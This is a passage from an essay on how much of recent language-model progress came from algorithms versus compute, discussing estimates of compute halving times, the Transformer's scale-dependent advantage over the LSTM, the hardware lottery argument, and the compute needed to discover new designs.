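N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. They assumed that new algorithms have the same effect as increasing N and D by a fixed percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than algorithms did.

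The MIT group estimates this progress at about 22,000-fold in total, while compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. If the compute needed for the same performance halves every eight months, it falls 22,000-fold in about nine and a half years. Over the same period, the two ends of the interval for the halving time give reductions of about 300-fold and about 9 million-fold, so the estimate is uncertain.

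Its main weakness, as in the image study, is that it uses the year as a proxy for ideas. Whitfill argued in 2025 that larger training runs in such samples also tend to be more efficient, and that correcting for this might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten. That would leave roughly 2,000-fold, close to the MIT group's 3,360, though the two corrections use different reasoning.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether ideas change the exponents instead. Of the roughly 90 versions of their formula, three allowed different or changing exponents. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, predicted held-out results best, explaining about 91 percent of the variance. The three alternatives explained between 88 and 91 percent. Published results don't clearly show whether progress came from a steady stream of ideas or from a few ideas that grow more valuable with scale.

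The MIT group's runs support the second reading. At small scale, all the changes they tested, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, together cut compute only 7.9-fold. Two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the 2022 rule for dividing compute, account for 88 percent of the extrapolated progress on a logarithmic scale. At a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of new algorithms may have given a gain of about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives over ten years.

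The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers keep training the same modern Transformer, which is twice as efficient as an ordinary one, while their compute budgets grow about fourfold a year. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM rises about 63 percent a year, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays twofold. Measuring against the LSTM would therefore show exponential algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything.

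The Transformer's gains over the LSTM therefore can't be credited to design or scale alone. The part visible in small runs comes from the design. The rest, which is most of the gain on these estimates, appeared only because budgets grew, but an LSTM given the same budgets would not have achieved it.

### Did the hardware pick the winner?

In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. The Transformer looks like a case of this, because GPUs are efficient at the large matrix multiplications that make up attention but are poorly suited to recurrence. Wu and colleagues' trained LSTM system took 3,028 seconds to translate a test set on a GPU, compared with 1,322 on two CPUs and 384 on Google's own TPU chip.

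The MIT results show the limits of this explanation. They count operations, so leaving a GPU idle doesn't count against an LSTM, yet the Transformer still needed far fewer operations. Hardware may have influenced the result less directly, because once Transformers were faster to train, researchers tuned and scaled them and left the LSTM's settings at large scale unexplored. That neglect would appear in the data as a worse exponent for the LSTM.

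Newer recurrent designs could provide a test of this, since they drop some of the features that made the LSTM slow. Hochreiter and colleagues introduced one such design, xLSTM (extended LSTM), in 2024. The MIT group left it out because they wanted a pre-Transformer baseline, so their 29-fold gap applies to the 2017 LSTM, not to recurrent networks in general.

Suppose a new recurrent network needed a tenth of the old LSTM's compute at every scale. On the fitted curves, it would roughly match the Transformer in the small runs. But if it kept the LSTM's exponent, it would again need ten times the Transformer's compute once the Transformer's compute had grown about 400-fold. Narrowing the gap permanently would take a steeper curve, and detecting one would require comparing the two designs over several orders of magnitude, with equal tuning for both.

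### Finding ideas takes compute too

Ideas that become more useful with scale are hard to recognise on small machines. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limited compute may therefore slow the discovery of new algorithms as well as their use. They add that some methods might even look worse than others at small scale and better at large scale.

Their curves offer a possible example. Extended to smaller amounts of compute, the curves for the LSTM and the Transformer cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM is better below that. This estimate is rough, because the crossing is a thousand times below the range of the fit. But 10¹³ FLOP is about 150 times what the 1989 digit network used, so a researcher who had thought of the Transformer in the 1990s might have tried it, seen no advantage over the LSTM and dropped it.

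By 2017, half a day of training on eight GPUs was enough to show the Transformer's advantage over recurrent networks. In 2025 Sutskever pointed out that the early breakthroughs had used few GPUs, and the record mostly supports him. AlexNet used two, and the 2014 translation system and the Transformer used eight each. Google's LSTM system used 96, but to scale up known ideas. On this evidence, a shortage of very large machines did not hold back the ideas of the 2010s.

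However, the number of GPUs in the final run doesn't account for the compute used to search for a design. Vaswani and colleagues report 18 variations on their small Transformer. At 12 hours each, the same as the small network's final run, these would have taken nine days on their machine. The paper's contribution note also credits one team member with testing "countless" model variants.

GPUs also differ in how much compute they provide. The eight GPUs that trained the Transformer could together do about 7.6 × 10¹³ operations a second by its inventors' estimate, around 24 times the peak speed of AlexNet's pair. At the speed of the 1989 workstation, the small Transformer's 12 hours of training would have taken around 400,000 years.
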